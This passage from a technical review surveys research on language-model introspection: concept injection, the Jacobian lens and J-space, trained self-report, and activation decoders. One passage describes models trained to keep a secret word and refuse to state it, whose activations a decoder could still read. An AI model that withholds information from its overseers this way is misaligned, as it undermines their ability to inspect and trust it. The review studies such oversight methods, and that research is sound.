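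Injection experiments test a small, selective sample of activation space. Gemma's activations have 5,376 dimensions, and 500 concept vectors can span at most 500 of them, or 9%. The vectors all come from the prompt "Tell me about" followed by a word, so they represent topics a model is about to discuss. They leave out most of what activations hold, such as grammar, position in the text and intermediate steps of a calculation, as well as directions with no name.

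Random vectors sample the space more evenly, and Lindsey's results with them allow a rough estimate of how many dimensions a model can monitor. The estimate assumes that detection depends only on the part of an injection that lies within r of the model's d dimensions, and that concept vectors lie entirely within those r dimensions. On average, a fraction r/d of a random vector's squared length lies there, so a random vector must be √(d/r) times as long as a concept vector to have the same effect. Opus 4.1 noticed concept vectors at strength 2, but random vectors only when they were as long as concept vectors at strength 8, a ratio of about 4. This would make r about one sixteenth of d, or 256 dimensions in a model of width 4,096.

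This is an illustration, not a measurement. Random vectors triggered fewer detections even at that length, and later layers may dampen these vectors for unrelated reasons. The result would also be the number of directions the model can detect, which can be much larger than the number it can tell apart.

Another limitation is that the injections into Gemma were four times as large as the natural difference between a prompt about a concept and an average prompt. Models often miss weaker injections. The labels in Li and colleagues' reporting task, by contrast, depend on the ordinary variation between sentences. A model that notices a fourfold "garlic" vector in an unrelated conversation may miss a natural change along the same direction, particularly when the text accounts for that change.

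Researchers can also inject vectors from the Jacobian lens, which finds the activation pattern that makes a model more likely to say a given word later. These vectors, too, can always be named, because each is derived from a word.

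## What the Jacobian lens finds a model able to say

In neurofeedback and concept injection, a researcher chooses directions and then tests whether a model can report or shift them. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues, 2026) starts instead with the words a model can say. It uses the Jacobian lens to find a direction for each token in the vocabulary, then measures how much of the model's activity lies along these directions and what the model uses that activity for. Most of the experiments are on Claude Sonnet 4.5, with some repeated on the smaller Haiku 4.5 and on Opus 4.5.

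### From an activation to a list of words

The Jacobian lens, or J-lens, measures how a small change to the activation at layer l for token t would change the final-layer activations for that token and all later ones. For a single prompt, a Jacobian matrix describes this effect. Gurnee and colleagues averaged these matrices over token positions and over 1,000 prompts of 128 tokens each:

J(l) = average of ∂h(final, t′) / ∂h(l, t) over prompts, t and t′ ≥ t

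For Sonnet 4.5 they stopped one layer short of the end, because including the last layer sometimes made the results noisier. To turn an activation into words, they multiply it by J(l) and then apply the model's own output matrix W, which has one row per token:

word scores = W · norm(J(l) h(l))

Here "norm" rescales the vector to a standard size. Each row of the product W J(l) is the J-lens vector for one word. The larger an activation's projection on that vector, the more the activation tends to make the model say the word, on average across contexts.

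A toy model with two-number activations and three words shows what the averaging does. Let the rows of W be (1, 0) for "bread", (0, 1) for "river" and (−1, −1) for "stone". Suppose the Jacobian has rows (0, 1) and (1, 1) in one context, and rows (0, 1) and (1, −1) in another. For the activation (1, 3), leaving out the rescaling, "bread" scores 3 in both contexts, while "river" scores 4 in the first and −2 in the second. The average Jacobian has rows (0, 1) and (1, 0), which gives scores of 3 for "bread", 1 for "river" and −4 for "stone". The logit lens, which skips the Jacobian, would score "river" highest.

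Gurnee and colleagues compared the lenses on six sets of prompts in which the model has to work out a concept that appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. The J-lens ranked the hidden concept higher than the logit lens did on all six sets, though the margin was modest on two. It beat the logit lens even when the average covered only ten prompts.

### Dividing an activation into two parts

A vocabulary has more words than an activation has dimensions, so there are many ways to write any activation as a weighted sum of J-lens vectors. Gurnee and colleagues narrow the choice by defining the J-space as the set of all sums of k J-lens vectors with non-negative weights, where k is usually 25 or less. The J-space component of an activation is the nearest point in this set, and the remainder is what is left after subtracting that component. An algorithm called gradient pursuit approximates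 the component by adding one vector at a time.

In the toy model, the J-lens vectors are (0, 1) for "bread", (1, 0) for "river" and (−1, −1) for "stone". With k = 1, the J-space consists of three half-lines from the origin, one along each vector. The nearest point to the activation (1, 3) is (0, 3), on the "bread" line. This component has 90% of the activation's squared length, and the remainder is (1, 0).

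### How much the J-space holds

The researchers estimated how many J-lens vectors are active at one token and layer by adding vectors to a sum until the next one improved the fit less than a random direction would. The typical count was near zero in the first third of the model and about 25 in the middle layers.

They then measured how much of the activations' variance that many J-lens vectors explain. A search through a large vocabulary will capture some variance by chance. In a hypothetical model with 128,000 random directions in 4,096 dimensions, for example, the best 25 would capture about 8% of a random activation. Gurnee and colleagues therefore subtracted what a random set of the same size captured. The remainder never exceeded 10% in the middle layers.

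However, 25 active vectors may represent fewer than 25 ideas, because several vectors can stand for the same idea. To count ideas, the researchers gave the model lists of 80 words and read the lens at each comma. They counted a word as present if it ranked in the top 25 in any middle layer. When the words were unrelated, only about six of the words already read were present at a time, and only one or two in any single layer. When the words came from one category, such as animals, nearly all 80 were present after the first few items, including words the model had not yet read. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), a summary for general readers, states that the J-space holds "only a few dozen concepts at a time". That figure describes active vectors, and the list experiment suggests that the number of separate ideas is much smaller.

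The middle band runs from about 38% to 92% of the way through the model. Below it, the lens gives mostly uninterpretable lists, and above it the lists mostly predict the next token. These boundaries come from the lens itself, so the researchers also looked for the lower one without using the lens. They replaced a country's name in a sentence with a weighted mixture of the input vectors for two countries, using 16 pairs of countries and 40 sentences. In the early layers, the activation shifted smoothly from one country to the other as the weights changed. From about the 38% mark, it stayed close to one country or the other and switched abruptly between them. This shows that the model's processing does change at that depth, but earlier layers may still hold content the model could say, in a form that an averaged Jacobian misses.

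### Thousands of directions, a few at a time

The J-space is a union of many cones of at most 25 dimensions each, pointing in different directions, unlike the small, fixed subspace that Li and colleagues' estimate of 32 to 128 controllable dimensions suggests. Gurnee and colleagues state that the J-lens vectors at a layer typically have full rank, meaning that they span the entire activation space. Enough of them, with negative weights allowed, can therefore reproduce any activation exactly. Similarly, the three half-lines of the toy model are each one-dimensional but together span the plane.

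| Quantity | Result for the J-space |
|---|---|
| Rank of all J-lens vectors at a layer | Typically full |
| J-lens vectors active at one token and layer | About 25 |
| Unrelated list words present at one token, all middle layers | About 6 |
| Unrelated list words present at one token and layer | 1 or 2 |
| Share of activation variance, beyond random directions | At most 10% |

Only a few J-space directions are therefore active at once, and they carry little of the variance, but the J-space still has high rank because those few can come from a large set of directions.

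But full rank is weak evidence of a wide reach, because a matrix of averages estimated from real activations will almost always have full rank, even if changes along most directions barely affect the output. The fraction of dimensions needed to capture most of the variance across the J-lens vectors is a better guide. It is small in the early layers and rises sharply where the middle band begins, and Gurnee and colleagues report that the vectors then span most of the residual stream. This is compatible with the finding that only about seven directions survive one pass through Llama-3.1-8B, because the surviving directions can differ between inputs.

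Even if the vectors span the space, the model may not be able to report thousands of independent directions. Gurnee and colleagues tested reports with items from 14 categories and with 100 injected concepts. To confirm a count in the thousands, researchers would need to test thousands of concepts and compute the rank of the resulting table of reports.

The J-space account predicts which principal components a model can control. A component should be easy to control if a positively weighted sum of a few J-lens vectors comes close to it, and hard to control if the sum needs hundreds of them. Its variance should matter only indirectly. Researchers could test this on Llama-3.1-8B by computing its J-lens vectors and comparing them with the components that passed and failed Li and colleagues' precision test.

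### Swapping soccer for rugby

To test whether reports depend on the J-space, the researchers told Sonnet 4.5 to think of a sport and then name it in one word. Just before the answer, "Soccer" ranked high in the lens, and the model answered "Soccer". They then exchanged the weights of the "Soccer" and "Rugby" vectors at every token:

h ← h + V(σ(c) − c)

V contains the two J-lens vectors, c contains their weights in the activation, and σ swaps the two weights. The part of the activation at right angles to both vectors stays the same. In the toy model, swapping "bread" and "river" turns (1, 3) into (3, 1), and "river" becomes the top word. After the swap in Sonnet 4.5, the model answered "Rugby". Across the 14 categories, such swaps moved the new item into the model's five most likely answers in 88% of trials.

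To test whether a different representation of the same sport would work equally well, the researchers made concept vectors with Lindsey's recipe and split each into a J-space component, which typically held only 6–7% of the vector's variance, and a remainder. With both parts scaled to the same size, swapping the J-space components put the new item among the five most likely answers in 59% of trials, compared with 5% for the remainders. When the researchers held the relevant J-space weights at their original values, swapping the remainders had no effect. The remainder seems to affect the answer only when later layers use it to write the concept back into the J-space.

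An injection experiment gave a similar result. If Sonnet 4.5's answer begins with a claim to have detected an injected thought, its most likely guess is "elephant" when nothing has been injected. When the researchers added the "lightning" vector to the tokens of the user's question, the model named lightning instead, and only at the point where it had to name the thought. The model named the injected concept for most of the 100 concepts tested. The remainders of the concept vectors produced few correct names, even at several times the strength. The experiment tests only naming, not detection, because the answer already begins by claiming a detection.

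The word "elephant" was already near the top of the lens while the model was reading the question, before it began to answer. Lederman and Mahowald treated Qwen's habitual guess of "apple" as a sign that the model detects injections without access to their content. But if Claude's default guess comes from something active in the J-space, a wrong guess could be an accurate report of an activation other than the injected one. Removing "elephant" from the J-space would be an easy way to test this, but Gurnee and colleagues didn't do it.

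### Whether the result is built into the method

The Jacobian lens looks for directions that make a word more likely, so the directions it finds will necessarily have that effect. This is most worrying for the experiments on reports, where swapping the "Soccer" and "Rugby" vectors should change which word the model outputs because of how the researchers constructed them.

That the remainders fail is also roughly what the definition predicts, because gradient pursuit removes most of what promotes the concept's name. In the toy model, the remainder (1, 0) scores exactly zero for "bread". The experiments do show that an average over a thousand unrelated prompts predicts the model's behaviour on new ones, which was not guaranteed. But the model might still be able to report the other 93% of a concept vector in another form, such as the 0 or 1 labels of a neurofeedback task.

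Tests of reasoning are less open to this objection, because the answer differs from the word in the vector. To complete "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the model has to identify the spider without mentioning it. The lens showed "spider" in the middle layers, and swapping "spider" for "ant" changed the answer from 8 to 6, although the researchers had selected the "ant" vector for its effect on the word "ant", not the number. On 50 questions of this kind, swaps redirected the answer in 70% of trials for Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and 54% for Haiku 4.5.

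Swapping the hidden concept took effect earlier than swapping the answer itself, by about 17 percent, which suggests that later layers computed the new answer from the swapped concept. The "ant" vector could still contain a trace of "6", but if that trace had produced the new answer, both swaps should have taken effect at the same depth.

Another experiment built representations of concepts without using the lens. For 90 two-step questions, the researchers averaged the model's activations over various prompts that implied the same hidden concept, then subtracted the average over all the concepts. The J-space component usually accounted for 10–15% of the resulting representation's variance.

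| What the researchers swapped | Answers that changed to match |
|---|---|
| J-lens vectors | 60% |
| J-space component of the averaged representation | 61% |
| Remainder | 28% |
| Remainder, with the J-space weights held fixed | 6% |

This is the best evidence that the division between the J-space and the remainder is more than a product of the method. The remainder redirected over a quarter of the answers, but most of this influence disappears if it can't pass through the J-space.

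One J-lens vector can also serve several computations. The same swap of "France" for "China" changed the model's answers about the capital, the language and the continent. Across 16 kinds of question about countries, months, animals and numbers, 76 of 192 swaps gave the expected answer at normal strength, and 101 did at double strength. At normal strength, 42 of 48 swaps worked for countries and none of 48 worked for numbers. Either the model computes with small numbers outside the J-space, or its working representation of a number differs from the vector for the number's name.

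The researchers also cite the model's wiring as evidence. In the middle layers, MLPs amplify J-lens vectors up to about ten times as strongly as random directions. However, J-lens vectors by construction favour directions that later layers pass on strongly, so some amplification is expected. A more convincing test disabled the 1% of middle-layer attention heads that best relay J-lens vectors from one token to another. The rate at which the model named an injected concept fell from 54% to 9%, whereas disabling the same number of random heads did not lower it. The effect on ordinary text was much smaller, with the most likely next token changing at 5% of positions, compared with 2% for random heads.

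### Thinking about citrus while copying a sentence

The control experiments resemble Lindsey's. The model copied a fixed sentence about a painting while following an instruction to think about citrus fruits. Partway through the word "crookedly", the lens ranked "orange" first across several layers, and in nearby layers it showed words such as "thinking" and "imagery". When the model was instructed to work out 3² − 2 instead, the lens showed "nine" and then, in later layers, "seven". The copied sentence contains none of these words.

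Without any instruction, the target words almost never reached the top of the lens. But for the citrus and arithmetic tasks, mentioning the target in the prompt put it there in most trials, and an instruction to concentrate on it added only a little. Much of the apparent control is therefore priming. The measure may also hide real differences, because it counts a trial as positive if the target comes first at any layer and any token. Prompts that called the target irrelevant to the task are better evidence of control, because they kept it out of the lens much more often than a bare mention did. Telling the model not to think about the target had almost no such effect.

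To see whether instructions can also change what lies outside the J-space, the researchers showed the model JavaScript code and asked it to imagine that the code was Python. They did the same with verb tense, part of speech and capital letters, using 24 examples of each. The instruction typically raised the lens reading for the name of the imagined property by several standard deviations. They also fitted a probe for the property itself and removed the probe's J-space component. The instruction moved this probe's reading by at most about one standard deviation, while text that really had the property moved it by three to six.

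The experiment supports a narrower claim than Anthropic's summary, which concludes that Claude has trouble modulating patterns outside the J-space. A model asked to imagine Python while reading JavaScript still needs to process the text as JavaScript, so the output of a probe for the actual language should not change. A fairer test of control would use a prompt that gives the model a reason to read the text differently.

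The experiments also give a rough idea of how much a model can hold in mind at once, which Li and colleagues could not estimate from prompts with a single target. Two topics fit easily. When the instruction named both citrus fruits and farm animals, they appeared at the same tokens about as often as chance would predict. Citrus fruits and the arithmetic problem competed, sharing a token 9% of the time, compared with 29% by chance. The answer to the problem reached the top five of the lens in 72% of trials, down from 95% when the instruction gave the problem alone.

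### What a model can do with its J-space suppressed

Some computations use a piece of information without drawing on its J-space copy. Gurnee and colleagues gave the model eight passages, each in an evident but unstated language such as Spanish, and replaced the language's J-lens vector with that of another language. When asked what language the passage was in, the model named the new one in essentially every trial. When asked for a famous author who wrote in that language, it switched from García Márquez to Victor Hugo. But when asked to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish. The word "Spanish" appeared about equally often in the lens for all of these tasks, so its presence there does not prove that the model is using it.

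In another experiment, the model continued text that had line breaks at a regular width. To do this well, it has to track the number of characters in each line, but no numbers appeared in the lens. When the researchers asked how long the line was, number words appeared in the lens at 20 tokens in one passage, and the model answered 46. Swapping the forties for the sixties changed the answer to 65, but the same swap did not move the line breaks when the model continued the text.

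The character count was outside the J-space under one prompt and inside it under another, so counting the directions in the J-space at a given moment underestimates how many the model could report if asked. The limit of about 25 active vectors applies to one token at one layer, not to everything a model can report across many prompts.

The researchers also suppressed the J-space as a whole. At every token, over a range of middle layers, they removed the ten most active J-lens vectors, except those for words the intact model was about to output. Most next-token predictions on ordinary text stayed the same, but accuracy on two-step questions fell from nearly perfect to nearly zero when they used the widest range of layers.

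Across fourteen tasks, the heaviest suppression barely changed Sonnet 4.5's scores on multiple-choice questions, sentiment, grammatical acceptability, picking the odd one out, and finding answers in a passage. It lowered the model's scores well below those of an unmodified Haiku 4.5 on analogies, summaries, translation, trivia, two-step questions, decoding a simple cipher, and writing sonnets. Scores on mathematics problems fell much less when the model could write out its working, presumably because the text then held the intermediate results.

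These results don't quite fit the usual description, that suppression spares automatic skills and damages reasoning. Anthropic says recalling simple facts doesn't involve the J-space, yet suppression made the model worse at trivia questions. The tasks it could still do mostly let it choose from options or copy from the prompt, whereas the ones it failed required it to produce new content. Suppression could therefore damage the retrieval of words the model will need a few tokens later, since the researchers spared only the ones it was about to say next. The results on mathematics and two-step questions favour the reasoning explanation, and suppression could have both effects.

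### Being able to say something and monitoring oneself

Most of what the lens finds is first-order content, about the text rather than the model, such as "Spanish" for the language of a passage or "spider" for the animal in a question. A model that can say these words has access to the results of its own processing, but it need not represent that it is processing anything. Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge that explicitly metacognitive words such as "thinking" and "focused" are not the norm in the lens, and that it's unclear whether the J-space contains representations of the model's own states or just more accessible representations of the world.

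The paper's arithmetic example shows how a model can have access to a result but not to the method that produced it. For the problem (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, the lens on Sonnet 4.5 showed 21, 42 and 49, in that order. It also showed the word "doubled", and swapping this for "tripled" changed the answer to 70, which is correct for tripling. But swapping the 4 or the 17 had essentially no effect, so the model seems to do the first addition outside the J-space and put only the result there. If asked how it got 21, the model could not use J-space content to describe the steps.

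Dehaene and Naccache, in *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* (2026), connect this to earlier work by the same Anthropic group, which found that a model's explanation of how it adds has little to do with how it actually adds. They suspect the J-space has limits similar to those of human introspection, but say the evidence is not yet sufficient.

### The invited commentaries

The neuroscientists Dehaene and Naccache helped develop the theory that inspired the study. In their account, information in the brain becomes conscious when it enters a "global workspace" that many specialised processes can read. They consider the J-space a landmark finding and believe it meets their criterion of global availability. They see only preliminary signs of self-monitoring, their second criterion and the one closer to metacognition.

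Dehaene and Naccache wrote their commentary while the study was still changing, partly in response to their questions, so it contains both objections and replies. They objected that 25 concepts was probably too high, because many of the words describe the same object or scene. The list experiment supports this, and they cite it as showing that the J-space holds only a small number of coherent ideas at a time. They suggest that the J-space may hold something closer to a single state of mind than to dozens of independent items.

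They also objected that the study had not shown "ignition", the sudden, all-or-nothing entry of information into the workspace that they regard as a signature of conscious access in the brain. The experiment with mixed countries partly answers this objection. When the mixture was even, the J-space in the middle layers settled on one country in most trials instead of representing both. Dehaene and Naccache accept that this result and the interference between citrus and arithmetic suggest that the system has limited capacity, but they find it unclear whether its limits resemble those of people.

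Another difference they list is that their theory predicts dedicated workspace neurons in the brain, whereas the J-space uses the same units as everything else in the model. They explain that many concepts can share the same dimensions without interfering as long as few are active at once. If so, the number of dimensions is a poor guide to how many different things a model can report.

The other responses appear in *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, 2026). One is by Patrick Butlin and other researchers who study whether AI could be conscious. Another is by Neel Nanda, who leads language model interpretability at Google DeepMind, and includes an independent replication of some of the findings on an open-weight model. Such replications are valuable because outsiders cannot inspect Claude's activations.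 Anthropic has also published code for the lens, and the website Neuronpedia has a demonstration on open models. Gurnee and colleagues say it is an open question whether small models have an equally rich J-space.

### Concepts without a single word

The J-lens has one vector per token, so it can identify only concepts that fit in one token. For "photosynthesis", it can show at best the fragment "phot". Gurnee and colleagues tested hidden concepts of one to four tokens, and the lens recovered the longer ones much less often. A modified lens worked about equally well at every length, so the drop didn't mean that the model had trouble with long words.

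The modified version, called the template lens, covers about 12,700 common words. For each word, the researchers collected passages that stop just before it, averaged the model's activations at that point, and computed the direction that best distinguishes these activations from those before other words. This direction is the word's template. In a question about the composer of *Swan Lake*, swapping the template for "Tchaikovsky" with the one for "Beethoven" changed the answer from Russian to German, but swapping the J-lens vectors for the first fragments of the names did not.

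A third method, the oracle lens, extends the idea to whole phrases. A trained model proposes phrases, another converts each phrase to a direction, and a weighted sum of these directions approximates the activation. In Haiku 4.5, the phrases explained 31% of the variance on average. This figure isn't directly comparable to the 10% limit for single words, because the researchers first rescaled the activations so that every direction had the same variance. Many of the phrases only predict the text that comes next.

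Even so, the result suggests that the J-space looks small partly because its vocabulary is small. Adding phrases can only expand what can be expressed, and nobody knows where that growth would stop. The 10% figure is best read as the share that single words can express, and the share that a model could express in phrases of any length may be considerably larger.

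## Whether training widens what can be reported

Most of the experiments so far kept the model's weights fixed, so with training a model might learn to report directions it had failed to report. Several groups have since trained models to report on themselves. A gain from training matters most for the dimension count if it extends to directions or concepts outside the training set, and if another model with the same training can't match it.

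### Training small models to locate an injection

Hahami and colleagues fine-tuned Llama models with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters to locate a disturbance in their own activations. They put ten neutral sentences in a prompt, injected a vector into one of them, and trained the model to give that sentence's number. The model can't solve this task through a general bias towards "yes" or by reading the text, which is the same wherever the vector is injected. They trained the models on vectors from 950 concepts and tested them on vectors from 50 others.

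The 1B model located an average of 9.6% of injections across layers and strengths before training and 60.6% afterwards, where chance is 10%. The 3B model improved from 14.4% to 34.7% and the 8B model from 16.8% to 28.3%. Before training, both larger models could locate every injection at their best combination of layer and strength, so training mainly helped them at other combinations. The preprint's appendix lists training layers from 0 to 15, which cover the whole 1B model but only half of the 8B model. If the researchers used this range for every model, it may explain why the 8B model gained least.

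The ability to locate injected concepts carried over to new concepts, but there is less evidence that it carries over to new kinds of direction. When the researchers trained the 1B model on random vectors instead of concept vectors, it located only 14.9% of the injected concepts. If training taught a general ability to detect disturbances, either kind of vector should have worked.

Hahami and colleagues also tested the models on a task they had not trained for, choosing which of two sentences had the stronger injection. The 1B model's average accuracy rose from 30.2% to 52.2%, which they interpret as a sign that it learned a general mechanism for reading its own activations. But a model that ignored the injections would score 50%, the same as chance, because each pair of sentences swaps strengths halfway through. The untrained model's 30.2% therefore means that it tended to pick the sentence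 with the weaker injection, and on average training only removed this tendency. Accuracy at the best combination of layer and strength is better evidence of transfer, since it rose from 49.9% to 100%. The larger models' averages rose by at most four points when the injection layer varied during training. Training with injections at one fixed layer raised the 8B model's average more, from 44.1% to 52.6%, but this is still close to chance.

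The preprint gives two different results for the 8B model trained on random vectors, 16.8% and 10%, so the figures for that model should be treated with some caution. The researchers did not train a second model to read the first one's disturbed activations, so the study can't show whether a model has any advantage in reading its own.

### Detectors that follow their training vectors

In *Steering Awareness*, Fonseca Rivera and Africa (2025) tested more directly whether training on some directions helps models report others. They fine-tuned seven models on 500 injected concepts, then tested them on 121 new ones. Before training, no model detected more than 8.1% of injections. After training, the models detected between 43.3% and 95.5%, with no false alarms, and the best model correctly named 71.2% of the concepts.

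The researchers made the training vectors much as Lindsey did, by subtracting an average over neutral words. They then tested vectors made by other methods, all scaled to the same length. Detection depended on how closely a vector's direction matched that of a vector made by the training method.

| How the researchers made the injected vector | Cosine with the training recipe | Detected |
|---|---|---|
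| Training recipe | 1.00 | 89% |
| Difference between cluster centres | 0.91 | 96% |
| Logistic regression | 0.86 | 91% |
| Ridge regression | 0.70 | 64% |
| First principal component | 0.29 | 1% |
| Random direction | 0.00 | 0% |

The last row has a zero partly because an eighth of the training examples contained random vectors, which the models had to learn to reject. But training did not teach the models to reject principal components, yet they missed the first one almost every time.

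These results also bear on whether variance limits access. Fonseca Rivera and Africa work out how well an ideal detector could do if natural activations were normally distributed with covariance Σ. Its ability to detect a vector v injected at strength α depends on the signal-to-noise ratio

SNR = α √(vᵀ Σ⁻¹ v)

For a unit vector along a principal component with variance λ, this ratio is α/√λ. At strength 2, it is 1 for a component with variance 4 and 10 for a component with variance 0.04. At least for an ideal detector, low variance makes an injection of a given size easier to detect, because there is less natural variation to hide it. It makes the neurofeedback reporting task harder, because the signal in that task is the natural variation itself. The trained models were not ideal detectors, since they ignored random directions, most of which have fairly low variance.

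As injected vectors passed through Gemma 2 9B, they gradually turned towards a shared direction. For 18 new concepts, the average cosine between the disturbance and this direction rose from about 0.2 at the injection layer to about 0.75 at the last layer. A model could therefore detect hundreds of concepts by monitoring that one direction, though it would need more than that to name them. The untrained model transformed injected vectors in a similarly predictable way, and the researchers suggest that training redirected an existing process towards the answer instead of building a new one.

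Training improved the models' ability to report injected vectors but not to resist their effects. Fonseca Rivera and Africa injected vectors that pushed five of the models towards wrong answers to factual questions. The versions trained to detect injections gave the wrong answer 4 to 25 percentage points more often than the originals. Training also damaged other abilities, most of all in Gemma, whose score on a set of school mathematics problems fell from 82.8% to 13.0%.

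### Reporting the weights behind a choice

In *Self-Interpretability*, Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025) studied quantities closer to what a user might ask about. They trained GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini to make choices on behalf of 100 characters. Macbeth, for example, chose between flats that differed in five respects, such as ceiling height. For each character, the researchers drew five random weights between −100 and 100, and the character always chose the option with the higher weighted sum. The training data included 50 choices per character but not the weights.

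The researchers then used 5,000 new choices to estimate the weights each model was using, and separately asked it how heavily it weighted each attribute. In GPT-4o, the reported and estimated weights correlated at 0.54. The original GPT-4o's answers to the same questions correlated with the estimated weights at only 0.10, so common sense doesn't explain the result. The model also never saw its own choices while reporting.

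Next they trained the models on correct reports for half of the characters and tested them on the other half.

| Correlation of reported with estimated weights | GPT-4o before | GPT-4o after | GPT-4o-mini before | GPT-4o-mini after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preferences from the first round of training | 0.54 | 0.74 | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| Preferences the model already had | 0.46 | 0.71 | 0.40 | 0.70 |

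The second row covers 100 new characters. The models had no training examples for these characters and relied on their existing ideas of what each would want. So the gain carried over to preferences the researchers had not instilled, but only within the same kind of decision.

This second row is weaker evidence of self-knowledge than the first. Most people prefer a bright flat to a dark one, and another model could probably guess that GPT-4o does too. Training could also have taught the models how to turn such guesses into numbers on the right scale. Plunkett and colleagues did not train another model to predict the weights, and they say they are agnostic about whether the models introspect. Training a model to choose in a certain way might also dispose it to describe that way of choosing without inspecting its internal state.

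The existing data could provide a partial check. Both models learned the same 500 random weights imperfectly, with correlations of 0.84 and 0.87 between intended and estimated weights. If GPT-4o's reports match its own estimated weights better than GPT-4o-mini's, the reports reflect something specific to GPT-4o. The reports may only reflect what both models learned from the same examples if they match both sets of estimated weights equally well.

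The 500 weights also describe behaviour rather than directions in activation space. A model could infer them by simulating a few choices, which is roughly how Binder and colleagues think models predict their own answers.

### Explaining features, and the advantage of being similar

A third study, *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2025), does include rival models. The researchers, a different group from the one that ran the neurofeedback experiments, trained several models to describe directions in Llama-3.1-8B's residual stream. The directions came from a sparse autoencoder, an auxiliary model that breaks activations down into many features, few of them active at a time. For a feature that responds to Tokyo, New York and Paris, a good description would be "city names". The researchers gave each model the feature's vector in place of an input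 word and trained it to produce the description.

They scored descriptions of 1,550 new features by their similarity to reference descriptions. They also tested whole activations and differences between pairs of activations, which were not in the training data. For these, the score is the correlation between how strongly each word in a text activates the vector and how strongly it should, according to the description. All scores in the table are out of 100.

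| Model giving the description | New features | Whole activations | Differences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 76.2 | 49.7 | 32.0 |
| Llama-3-8B | 77.0 | 49.3 | 32.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 77.1 | 46.9 | 29.9 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 74.1 | 33.8 | 20.6 |
| Qwen3-8B | 70.3 | 21.1 | 12.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B without training | 40.1 | 43.3 | 21.0 |
| Description of the most similar training feature | 58.5 | 38.9 | 18.5 |

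Training helped with new features and carried over to the other two kinds of vector, although the gain on whole activations was only about six points. But the autoencoder has 131,000 features per layer in a space of 4,096 dimensions, so each new feature is almost certainly a combination of features from the training set rather than a new dimension. Copying the description of the nearest training feature already scores 58.5.

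Llama-3.1-8B explained itself much better than Qwen explained it, but no better than Llama-3-8B did, a separate release with similar activations. The researchers attribute this pattern to the similarity in activations. Results from the 70B model support their explanation. Its activations have a different width, so it needs a translation step. It scored 33.8 on whole activations when the researchers fitted this step in advance to align the two models' activations, and 12.6 when the step started from random numbers. A model can therefore fail to explain another model because it receives the activations in an unfamiliar format, even if no self-knowledge is involved.

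The same study contains a test closer to self-report. The researchers added a hint such as "Hint: A" to multiple-choice questions and trained Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B to predict whether Qwen's answer would change without it, and to what. Qwen was exactly right 83.4% of the time and Llama 58.1%. The task uses no vector from Qwen's activations, so Llama didn't have to translate one. Without training, Qwen was right only 8.9% of the time, mainly because it rarely acknowledged that a hint would make a difference. Like Binder and colleagues' experiments, the result supports the claim that models have privileged access to their own behaviour, but it doesn't show how many internal directions they can monitor.

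### Self-report and decoding

In most of their experiments, Li, Guo and colleagues kept the target model fixed and trained a copy of it to explain the target. The copy works as a decoder because it reads a vector that the researchers took from the target. In a self-report, by contrast, the network that produces an activation also has to describe it in the same run, using only the layers that come after it.

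When Llama-3.1-8B reports on an activation from layer 16, only the last 16 of its 32 layers can detect the relevant information and turn it into words. A decoder that receives the same activation at its input can use all 32. The decoder also receives the vector in isolation, with a question about it, whereas the model has to find the vector among everything else it is processing. A decoder's success therefore shows that the information is present, as a probe's does, but not that the model could report it.

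*Activation Oracles* (Karvonen, Chua and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the difference with decoders, which are copies of language models trained on about a million examples to answer questions about activations. The researchers tested one on 20 versions of Gemma 2 9B, each trained to give hints about a secret word without saying it. Although the decoder had not been trained on activations from models with secrets, it named the word in 21% of cases, compared with 4% for the best other method that reads activations.

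The secret-keeping models had been trained to withhold the word and would not state it when asked, though a close copy of the same network could sometimes read it from their activations. Their refusal therefore doesn't show that they were unable to report it. If researchers counted reportable directions only from a model's answers, they would miss any that it had learned to withhold.

A decoder's answers need careful interpretation, even as evidence of what activations contain. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) warns that a decoder can reconstruct the surrounding text from an activation and base its answer on that text. *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (2025) found that on some tasks, descriptions of activations added no information beyond the input text. This problem doesn't arise with the secret words, because they don't appear in the prompts.

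By this standard, the injection studies by Hahami and colleagues and by Fonseca Rivera and Africa train self-report, since the model answers in the same run that contains the injection. But Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel object in *Can LLMs Introspect?* that fine-tuning may install a mechanism for one task instead of revealing a general ability. The failure on new kinds of vector supports this objection. However, changing only the prompt greatly raised detection in Pearson-Vogel and colleagues' experiment, so at least some of the information was available for report before any such training. Training might therefore help a model use existing signals better without adding many new directions it can report.

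### Moving a cursor with brain activity

Li, Xiong and colleagues compare their estimate of a low-dimensional metacognitive space with neuroscientists' results on a similar question in animals. In Sadtler, Quick and colleagues' *Neural constraints on learning* (2014), two monkeys moved a cursor by changing the activity of 85 to 91 neural units, each the signal from one electrode in the motor cortex.

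The activity of 90 units could vary in 90 independent ways, but units that share inputs tend to rise and fall together. Each day, the researchers used factor analysis, a relative of principal component analysis, to find ten dimensions that captured most of this shared variation. They call this ten-dimensional space the "intrinsic manifold". It is linear, so its dimensions are comparable to a count of principal components, not to the intrinsic dimension of a curved surface.

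A computer turned activity into cursor movement in two steps:

z = L u

velocity = K z

Here u holds the activity of the roughly 90 units, z holds ten numbers that describe the position within the manifold, and the velocity has horizontal and vertical components. Once a monkey could control the cursor well, the researchers changed either K or L. If they changed K, the monkey could still succeed with its usual patterns of activity but had to learn how each one now moved the cursor, but if they changed L, it had to produce new patterns.

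For example, suppose two neurons always fire equally, so their natural patterns are (1, 1), (2, 2) and so on, which lie on a line. Suppose also that the cursor's speed is the sum of the two firing rates. A new mapping inside the manifold might use minus the sum, so the animal only needs to reverse what it does. A mapping outside the manifold might use the difference, which is zero for every natural pattern, so the animal can't move the cursor until it makes the neurons fire unequally. The changes in the experiment were less extreme, and the researchers chose them so that both kinds disrupted performance equally at first.

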